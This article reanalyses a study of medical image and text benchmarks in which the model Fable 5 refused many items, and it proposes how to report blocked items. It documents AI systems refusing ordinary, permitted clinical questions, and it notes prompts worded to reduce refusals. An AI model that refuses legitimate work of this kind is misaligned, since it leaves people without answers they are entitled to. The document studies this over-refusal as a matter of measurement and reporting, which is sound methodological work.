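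The paper also rules out an effect of symptom codes linked to early death, but it does so too quickly. Fable 5 refused 100% of the 621 cases with such a code and 98.6% of the 501 without one. If the codes were irrelevant, all seven cases that it did not refuse would fall in the second group by chance only about once in 290 times.

Fable 5's first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered after the wording was changed. The other models were right in 20.9% to 27.7% of cases, but they were scored on the whole benchmark. More than half of the benchmark's cases came from RAMEDIS, which consists largely of severe metabolic disorders in children, but only two of the 104 did. The researchers warn that the 104 cases are not a representative sample.

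### Why no refusal reached the fallback model

At launch, Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 would answer the queries that Fable 5's safeguards flagged. Okonkwo and colleagues checked their records and found Fable 5 listed as the model for all 1,945 refusals. They concluded that the system had not passed these requests to another model.

That conclusion is right but unsurprising, because the API uses fallback only when a developer turns it on. Without fallback, a request blocked at the start returns an empty reply under Fable 5's name, according to Anthropic's documentation from June.

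The refusal rates therefore apply to the API's default setting, which is suitable for testing Fable 5's own ability. Someone asking the same questions in Anthropic's app might have received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The app sent that model almost half of the health questions that Adiniaev and colleagues entered in June.

The records also suggest that refusals happened at different stages. Of the 305 refusals on MedXpertQA's text questions, 266 were empty and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. Most of the 39 were probably cut off, but some may have been finished answers that matched the list of refusal phrases. If all 39 were finished and correct, Fable 5's accuracy on the full set would rise by 1.6 percentage points.

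### PathVQA: an unsettled order

The paper reports that Fable 5 got 29.3% of the answered PathVQA items right and that Opus 4.8 got 21.6%. Fable 5 refused 71 of the 171 items, which leaves 100, but a score out of 100 items would be a whole percentage. The reported figure and its confidence interval match 29 correct out of 99. The score evidently leaves out one answered item, perhaps because the program could not read the reply.

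Opus 4.8's score appears under a heading that gives 100 items, but its confidence interval matches 37 correct out of all 171. If Fable 5's refusals count as misses, so that both scores cover all 171, the order changes:

- Fable 5: 29 ÷ 171 = 17.0%
- Opus 4.8: 37 ÷ 171 = 21.6%

The paper doesn't report how Opus 4.8 did on the 100 images that both models answered, but we can calculate the limits:

- If all 37 of its correct answers were on images that Fable 5 refused, it got 0 of the 100 right, or 0%.
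- If none of them were, it got 37 of the 100 right, or 37%.

Fable 5's 29.3% lies between these limits, so the published figures don't establish which model did better on the shared images.

However, Fable 5 was probably ahead on the 100 shared images. For Opus 4.8 to lead, at least 30 of its 37 correct answers would have to be among them, while an even spread would put about 22 there. That would require the safeguards to have removed mostly images that were hard for Opus 4.8. This is possible, but nothing in the paper suggests it.

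An even spread would put Fable 5 ahead 29 to 22, a lead that could still easily be due to chance. The paper's appendix lists 14 PathVQA items that only Fable 5 got right. Since Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by seven items, Opus 4.8 must have got at least seven items right that Fable 5 got wrong. With a split of at least 14 to 7, McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.19 or more.

Fable 5's lead over the other two models is more certain. Opus 4.6 got 15 of the 171 right and GPT-5 got nine, so neither could have matched Fable 5's 29 correct answers on any subset.

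Those low scores may partly reflect the scoring method, which marks a reply correct only if it matches the key exactly or if one contains the other. In a SLAKE example from the appendix, the question is which plane a CT image shows, and the key is "Transverse Plane". Fable 5 answered "Axial (transverse) plane" and was the only model marked correct. An answer of just "axial" would have been marked wrong, although radiologists use "axial" and "transverse" for the same plane. Scoring against a fixed key avoids the risk of a biased judge, but it can reward a model for including the expected word.

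### MedXpertQA's images: a lead that survives

MedXpertQA's image questions are multiple choice, so wording matters less. Fable 5 refused 32 of the 400 items and got 295 of the other 368 right. GPT-5's published 67.2% corresponds to 269 correct out of all 400, but the heading again gives only the number of items Fable 5 answered.

GPT-5 would have done best on the shared items if it had been wrong about all 32 that Fable 5 refused, and worst if it had been right about all 32:

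| Treatment | Fable 5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Items Fable 5 answered | 295 ÷ 368 = 80.2% | 237 ÷ 368 to 269 ÷ 368, or 64.4% to 73.1% |
| All items, refusals wrong | 295 ÷ 400 = 73.8% | 269 ÷ 400 = 67.2% |
| All items, refusals right | 327 ÷ 400 = 81.8% | 269 ÷ 400 = 67.2% |

Fable 5 leads in every row, regardless of what would have happened on the refused items. The two Opus models scored lower than GPT-5 on the full set, and neither could have matched Fable 5 on the shared items.

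The size of the lead is less certain. The paper's figures suggest 13 percentage points, but the lead could be anywhere from 7 to 16 points on the shared items. If refusals count as wrong answers, it is 6.5 points.

The paper's conclusion describes the lead as "non-overlapping" even when refusals are included, but the 95% intervals overlap, at 69.2% to 77.8% for Fable 5's score of 73.8% and 62.5% to 71.7% for GPT-5. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when both models saw the same questions. If the two models' results had been unrelated, one would have been right and the other wrong on about 167 of the 400 items, and a lead of 26 correct answers would have a *p*-value of about 0.05. Models tend to find the same questions hard, which would mean fewer such items and a lower *p*-value. The lead is therefore probably real, but a proper test would need both models'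 results on each item.

### MedQA: nearly everyone is right

On MedQA, Fable 5 comes last if refusals count as misses, with 79.7%. The paper puts it first after removing them, with 96.6% against GPT-5's 96.0%. Checking this takes four steps:

1. Fable 5 answered 1,273 − 222 = 1,051 questions and got 1,015 right, so it gave 36 wrong answers.
2. GPT-5's 96.0% means 1,222 right and 51 wrong out of 1,273.
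3. GPT-5's lowest possible score on the shared questions assumes that it was right about all 222 refused ones. It is (1,222 − 222) ÷ 1,051 = 95.1%.
4. The highest possible score depends on another count in the paper. Fable 5 missed 258 questions in total, and all three other models got 215 of these right. At most 36 of the 215 were wrong answers, so at least 179 were refusals. GPT-5 therefore made at most 222 − 179 = 43 of its 51 errors on refused questions and at least eight on shared ones. Its highest possible score is (1,051 − 8) ÷ 1,051 = 99.2%.

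Fable 5's 96.6% is inside that range, so either model could have been ahead. If the refused questions were of average difficulty for GPT-5, it would have scored about 96% on the shared questions, so the two models were probably about equal.

Difficulty doesn't explain most of these refusals, as the paper concludes. The other three models each answered between 81% and 97% of the refused questions correctly. But MedQA is easy for current models, and the same three each answered between 85% and 94% of the whole benchmark correctly, so the refused questions weren't necessarily easier than the rest.

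### How much of the main claim holds

The same calculation is possible for every benchmark. The table compares Fable 5 with its closest rival on the items that both models answered:

| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Closest rival | Ahead on shared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, images | 80.2% | GPT-5, 64.4% to 73.1% | Fable 5 |
| MedXpertQA, text | 66.1% | GPT-5, about 48% to 63% | Fable 5 |
| VQA-RAD | 45.8% | Opus 4.8, 41.9% | Fable 5, perhaps by chance |
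| SLAKE | 45.3% to 53.0% | Opus 4.8, 47.0% | Unclear |
| PathVQA | 29.3% | Opus 4.8, 0% to 37% | Unclear |
| MedQA | 96.6% | GPT-5, 95.1% to 99.2% | Unclear |
| PubMedQA | 81.3% | Opus 4.6, 70.8% to 95.8% | Unclear |
| RareBench, first diagnosis | 4 of 6 | GPT-5, 0 to 6 of 6 | Unclear |

Fable 5 ranked first on both MedXpertQA sets even with its refusals counted as misses, so the claim holds for those sets whether or not the refusals are removed.

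On VQA-RAD, no refusals complicate the comparison, but Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 82 correct answers to 75. The appendix lists 12 questions that only Fable 5 got right, so Opus 4.8 must have got at least 5 right that Fable 5 missed. The *p*-value for the difference between the two models is therefore at least 0.14.

On SLAKE, the refusals came from Opus 4.8, not from Fable 5 as usual. Opus 4.8 refused 18 of the 250 questions, and its published score of 47.0% is 109 correct out of the 232 it answered. If its refusals are counted as misses, it scores 43.6%, against 49.2% for Fable 5. On the 232 questions that both models answered, Fable 5 could have been slightly ahead or slightly behind.

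Fable 5 probably did better than Opus 4.6 on PubMedQA. Opus 4.6 got 76.6% of all the questions right, and it would have beaten Fable 5 on the questions both models answered only if it had got fewer than 116 (58%) of the 200 questions Fable 5 refused right. Fable 5's lead is a reasonable inference, but the paper presents it as a measured result.

The researchers also conclude that Fable 5 is limited by its willingness to answer, not its ability. This fits MedQA, where its low overall score came mostly from refusing questions that the other models got right. It doesn't follow for RareBench, where six scored answers provide almost no evidence about ability. A developer who used the API without fallback would still have received fewer correct answers from Fable 5 than from any of the other models on MedQA, PubMedQA and RareBench.

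Several statements in the text also disagree with the paper's own figures:

- The text says that Fable 5 moves from last to first on every benchmark with substantial refusals. It was already first on both MedXpertQA sets, and second on PathVQA.
- It attributes GPT-5's "higher raw scores" on PathVQA to a greater willingness to answer. GPT-5's score there was lower, with nine correct answers to Fable 5's 29.
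- It says that refusals appeared on five benchmarks, but the counts show six.
- It gives Opus 4.6 a PathVQA score of 7.6%, while the table gives 8.8%.
- It says that Fable 5's RareBench accuracy of 0.36% is based on six responses. The figure is four correct out of all 1,122 cases, and four out of six would be 67%.

A smaller problem is that the denominators leave out some answered items. The published 66.1% on MedXpertQA's text questions is possible only if five to eight answered items are missing, much like the one missing from PathVQA. Dropping unreadable replies makes a model look slightly better than it was, though the effect on this score is tiny.

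### Tests of later Fable models

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper or repeated the study with a later Fable model. Other evaluations show that refusals continued to affect scores, although most of those evaluations didn't use medical images.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), an independent evaluation from launch day in June, also found many refusals through the API. Vals AI turned on fallback to Opus 4.8, which mainly affected four benchmarks, including MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. Fable 5 came first on MMMU with 89.31%, but some of the answers counted in that score came from Opus 4.8.

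Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, after narrowing the biology classifier for Fable 5. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), refusals "remain frequent" on biology and cybersecurity tasks. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran the new model 10,552 times on its own biology benchmarks. On one of them, the model answered only seven of 100 tasks. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, but it often refused to interpret human genomes.

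LatchBio avoided ranking Fable 5.1 against Opus 5 by score because so few tasks remained and the ones Fable 5.1 attempted differed in difficulty. It also found that the surrounding software affected how often the model refused. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi but 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. Okonkwo and colleagues' refusal rates may also depend partly on their set-up.

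A newer version of a model can be blocked more often than the one before it. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, content filters blocked Fable 5 on 206 of 600 attempts and Fable 5.1 on 585. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 attempts that got through, but 14 attempts are far too few to rank it against models that answered nearly all 600.

Gurram and colleagues got very few unreadable replies from Fable 5.1 and some other models, but only on scans and colonoscopy images. Fable 5 had also refused none of the questions about scans in VQA-RAD and SLAKE. It is unknown whether later versions still refuse many pathology images.

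Fallback can also affect the scores of the newest version, Fable 5.2. It scores 43.9% on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a text benchmark about long medical records, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 41.7%. The result is listed with "Default Fallback", so another model may have written some of the answers, and the 2.2-point lead could depend on them.

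## Reporting blocked items, and checking a published comparison

The counts published by Okonkwo and colleagues leave five comparisons unclear. A file with one row per question, showing whether each model answered and whether its answer was right, would have settled them. Researchers who log each reply already have this information, so publishing it takes little extra work.

### What to publish

A reader should be able to rescore the models under a different rule from the one the researchers chose. For that, the report needs to give the number of blocks for each model and image type, coverage beside every accuracy figure (including those in the abstract), the scoring and retry rules, the settings and the test dates. It should also rank the models under at least two rules, such as counting blocks as misses and scoring only the common subset of images that no model blocked.

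The specimen below shows one way to set this out. **All of its details and numbers are invented.**

| Invented example: 300 images | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Access route | Vendor's API | Vendor's API |
| Test dates | March 2 to 6 | March 2 to 6 |
| Filter and fallback | Default filter, fallback off | Default filter, fallback off |
| Retry rule | First reply scored; only technical failures resent | Same |
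| Skin photographs (120) | 18 blocked, 76 correct | 3 blocked, 75 correct |
| Pathology slides (100) | 2 blocked, 63 correct | 27 blocked, 52 correct |
| Scans (80) | 0 blocked, 56 correct | 0 blocked, 59 correct |
| Filter blocks and trained refusals | 16 and 4 | 30 and 0 |
| Coverage | 280 ÷ 300 = 93.3% | 270 ÷ 300 = 90.0% |
| Answered-only accuracy | 195 ÷ 280 = 69.6% | 186 ÷ 270 = 68.9% |
| All-items accuracy | 195 ÷ 300 = 65.0% | 186 ÷ 300 = 62.0% |
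| Worst-case bounds | 65.0% to 71.7% | 62.0% to 72.0% |
| Common subset (252 images) | 173 correct, 68.7% | 178 correct, 70.6% |

X ranks first when blocks count as misses, and Y ranks first on the common subset. To avoid misleading readers, an abstract would need to give both results: "X gave more correct answers (195 against 186 of 300), but Y was more accurate on the 252 images that both models answered." It would also need to give the number of blocks for each model.

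The rows for each image type matter because the two filters tend to block different types of image. Y's service blocked more than a quarter of the slides, which a pathologist would want to know but couldn't tell from Y's reasonable-looking overall coverage of 90%.

The accompanying file needs only six columns: the item identifier, the image type, the model, the attempt number, the outcome code and whether the answer was correct. One row might read "item 147, pathology slide, model Y, attempt 1, blocked on input, no answer". With these columns, a reader can calculate every score in the table and run a paired test.

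### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Medical researchers have checklists of what a paper should include. The three most relevant here have no item that names safety blocks, but some items cover them in general terms.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items to report in studies of diagnostic accuracy. Item 15 is "how indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled", where the index test is the one being evaluated. Item 16 covers how "missing data" were handled. A block belongs under item 16 because it produces no result, while an abstention belongs under item 15.

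A researcher could satisfy the wording of item 16 by writing "we excluded missing answers" without saying how many. Item 19 helps by requiring a diagram of how participants (here, images) moved through the study, but a diagram with one total for all the models wouldn't show which model's filter removed the images.

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) adapted this list to artificial intelligence in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. STARD-AI has 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a checklist that one research group completed for its study protocol. The items on indeterminate and missing results are neither new nor revised. They are items 19 and 20 in another completed form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, and have the same wording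 as in 2015. Item 40b, on whether outputs are "stored, auditable and available for evaluation", would be especially useful for blocks, because a researcher who complies will have kept the refusals.

TRIPOD-LLM covers medical studies of language models more broadly. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask researchers to "provide reasons for omitting any data" (item 5e). That item is in the section on datasets, so it isn't clear whether it covers a missing answer as well as a missing image. In other items, they ask for the model's version, its settings and, for closed models, the date the researchers ran it.

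The CHART guideline is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, it emphasises details such as model identifiers, how researchers submitted their questions and the archiving of responses. With a complete archive, someone could count refusals later even if the researchers had not.

Researchers can therefore report blocked images under the existing items, but they can also complete the checklist without saying how many were blocked for each model. Many researchers also leave out details that the guidelines name. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic accuracy studies from *European Radiology*, and fewer than 20% reported how they handled indeterminate results.

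Studies of language models have similar gaps. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024. Only 28% gave the exact model version, 36% the date of access and 23% the number of times the researchers submitted each question. Reporting of these details did not clearly improve after TRIPOD-LLM appeared online in July 2024, though many of the later studies were probably under way by then. Suh and colleagues did not check whether the studies reported refusals.

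### Four comparisons from 2026

Four recent papers show how differently researchers treat blocked items. They are a small sample, not a survey, so they can't show how common each practice is.

- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave five models 298 radiology questions in Chinese and English, 198 of them with images.
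- Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, tested three models on chest X-rays showing tubes and catheters.
- Huang, Samvelian and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, used a training examination for radiologists with 106 questions. Five of the models also answered the 64 questions with images.
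- Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology*, asked four models 208 image questions from a medical school.

| Comparison | Refusals mentioned? | Refusals counted? | How a refusal affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, none occurred | Not applicable |
| Güzel and colleagues | Yes | Only as part of all failures | The image is dropped for every model |
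| Huang and colleagues | No | No | Not stated, but probably counts as wrong |
| Lu, Cheng and Gopalan | No | No | Any refusal would make the question wrong |

Liu and colleagues report in one sentence that all five models gave valid responses to all 298 questions, with "no missing, refused, excluded, or imputed observations". The rule for scoring blocked items therefore makes no difference to their results. They also give the access routes, the test dates and a list of question identifiers. But their methods section doesn't mention retries, so some valid responses might have come on a second attempt.

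Güzel and colleagues started with 5,000 X-rays. They got no usable result from GPT-4o for 20 of them, from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview for 47, and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 122. Claude's failures were mostly refusals such as "I can't review this image, because it is a medical file", while the other two models mainly returned empty or badly formatted replies. The researchers dropped every X-ray on which any model had failed, which left a common subset of 4,813.

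The paper attributes the refusals to Claude's safety classifier. But a reply written as an ordinary sentence looks more like a refusal the model was trained to give, and the API's stop reason could have helped settle which it was. The failure counts also don't reliably show which model is most willing to answer, because only GPT-4o received a system message telling it to avoid refusals.

These details appear in the methods section. The results section attributes all the missing X-rays to "technical processing limitations", and the flow diagram's caption also describes the problem as technical. The researchers completed a STARD-AI checklist, but someone who read only the results would not learn that a model had refused anything.

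Güzel and colleagues did check which X-rays were missing. At least one model failed on 2.4% of X-rays showing one device and 6.5% of those showing two or more (106 of 1,619). They warn that their scores may therefore be slightly too high for complicated cases. The analysis combines the three models' failures, so it doesn't show whether Claude's refusals followed this pattern.

Huang and colleagues define accuracy as correct answers divided by questions "attempted", which might exclude refusals. They used the models' consumer interfaces and don't give test dates. Their prompt told each model that "no harm will come to any patients" because this was only a practice exam. This may have reduced refusals, but the paper reports no count that would confirm it.

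Lu, Cheng and Gopalan asked every question three times and marked it correct only if all three answers were right. This rule increases the effect of occasional blocks. Suppose a model is right whenever it answers, but a filter blocks 10% of its attempts at random. The chance of three unblocked attempts is 0.9³, or 73%, so the model would lose 27% of the marks. The reviewers read all 2,496 replies and could have counted refusals, but the paper doesn't report a count.

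### Checking a paper that doesn't report refusals

The first step is to search the whole paper, including the methods and supplement, for words such as "refused", "declined", "excluded", "missing", "valid" and "successfully processed". Searching only the results section of Güzel and colleagues' paper would have missed Claude's refusals.

The next check is whether every model was scored on the same number of items. Researchers may report different numbers for different models, or one number in the methods and a smaller one in a table. If they publish only percentages, the reader can multiply each by the supposed number of items, and the result should be close to a whole number. Fable 5's 29.3% on PathVQA, for example, can't be a score out of 100.

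A whole number doesn't prove that the denominator is right. Huang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 46.9% of the image questions right, which matches 30 out of 64. But it also matches 23 out of 49, which would mean that the score left out 15 questions. The confidence interval can distinguish the two:

| Possible count | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 64 | 46.9% | 35.2% to 58.9% |
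| 23 of 49 | 46.9% | 33.7% to 60.6% |

The published interval is 35.2% to 58.9%, so the denominator was 64. The totals also agree. Claude's 92.9% on the 42 written questions is 39 correct, and adding its 30 correct image answers gives 69, which is the published 65.1% of 106. The same check works for the other four models that answered image questions, so Huang and colleagues evidently did not drop any questions from the scores. Either every model answered every question or they counted refusals as wrong.

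If the paper gives the number of missing items, the reader can calculate worst-case bounds. Güzel and colleagues report that Gemini was right about the presence or absence of a breathing tube in 89.4% of the 4,813 shared X-rays, and Claude in 82.5%. These figures correspond to about 4,303 and 3,971 correct answers. To test Gemini's lead on all 5,000, we assume that it was wrong about all 187 dropped X-rays and Claude was right about them:

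- Gemini's lowest score: 4,303 ÷ 5,000 = 86.1%
- Claude's highest score: (3,971 + 187) ÷ 5,000 = 83.2%

Gemini stays ahead in this comparison, one of 12 in the study, which covers four devices and three pairs of models. The published order holds in ten of the 12. It doesn't hold for Gemini against GPT-4o on feeding tubes or for Gemini against Claude on Swan–Ganz catheters, which measure pressure near the heart. Güzel and colleagues had found no significant difference in either case, so the dropped X-rays don't undermine any ranking that the paper claims for detecting devices.

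The paper's main finding, that the models rarely notice a misplaced device, also mostly holds despite the dropped X-rays. Gemini did best on central venous catheters, detecting 101 of the 347 misplaced ones (29%). Even if all 187 dropped X-rays had shown a misplaced catheter and Gemini had detected every one, it would have found only 54%. The study has far fewer misplaced breathing and feeding tubes (10 and 38), so missing X-rays could change those results more.

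When a paper doesn't report the number of refusals, readers can't calculate bounds, but they can work out how many hidden refusals it would take to change the models' ranking. If the leading model had no refusals and has *g* more correct answers than its rival, the rival would overtake it only if more than *g* of the rival's apparent errors were refusals on questions it would have got right.

| Comparison | Leader | Rival | Rival's errors | Hidden refusals needed |
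|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, all 106 questions | Gemini 3 Pro, 81 correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 69 correct | 37 | 13 |
| Lu, Cheng and Gopalan, 208 questions | ChatGPT-5.1, 157 correct | Gemini 2.5, 124 correct | 84 | 34 |

Thirteen hidden refusals out of 106 questions would be a lot, but some models have refused more than that in other tests. Huang and colleagues found no significant differences between the models, so no claimed ranking depends on this. In the medical school study, refusals would have to account for at least 34 of Gemini's 84 errors, and Gemini would have to have answered those questions correctly on all three attempts if it hadn't refused. That seems unlikely, especially since two reviewers read every reply, but the published figures don't rule it out.

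As a last resort, a reader could ask the researchers how many of each model's 624 replies were refusals, since Lu, Cheng and Gopalan offer aggregated data on request. The answer would be four numbers and would not reveal any exam questions.

### The costs of publishing more

Publishing a benchmark's questions can spoil it. Vendors may train later models on them, and students may see questions that a school wants to reuse. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan withheld their questions for "assessment security". Researchers can avoid these problems by publishing the outcome file with random identifiers and leaving out the questions and images. They also need to leave out the full replies, because a reply often repeats much of the question. Readers can still recalculate every score. An outside reviewer could read the replies under a confidentiality agreement to check whether the researchers coded refusals correctly.

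An image licence that permits research use doesn't necessarily permit republication. If the images come from a public collection, the researcher can publish the collection's identifiers instead. Güzel and colleagues did this for all 5,000 X-rays they sampled, so anyone with access to the collection can test the same ones. They could also have added a column showing which models failed on each X-ray, without risking a breach of the licence.

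Reporting results under several scoring rules also makes it easier to pick a favourable one. In the invented example, X's vendor could advertise a lead of 65.0% to 62.0%, and Y's vendor a lead of 70.6% to 68.7%. To prevent this, the researcher should choose a main rule that fits the study's question before the test and record it in a dated public protocol. The paper should report that result first and give the others in the same table, whichever model they favour.

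The guidelines only partly support this. Under TRIPOD-LLM, researchers should report performance on "pre-specified metrics", but the items on protocols and registration apply only to evaluations in healthcare settings, so a benchmark study can comply without a public protocol. Under STARD 2015, every diagnostic accuracy study should provide both a protocol and a registration number. Only one of the 114 studies from *European Radiology* gave a registration number.
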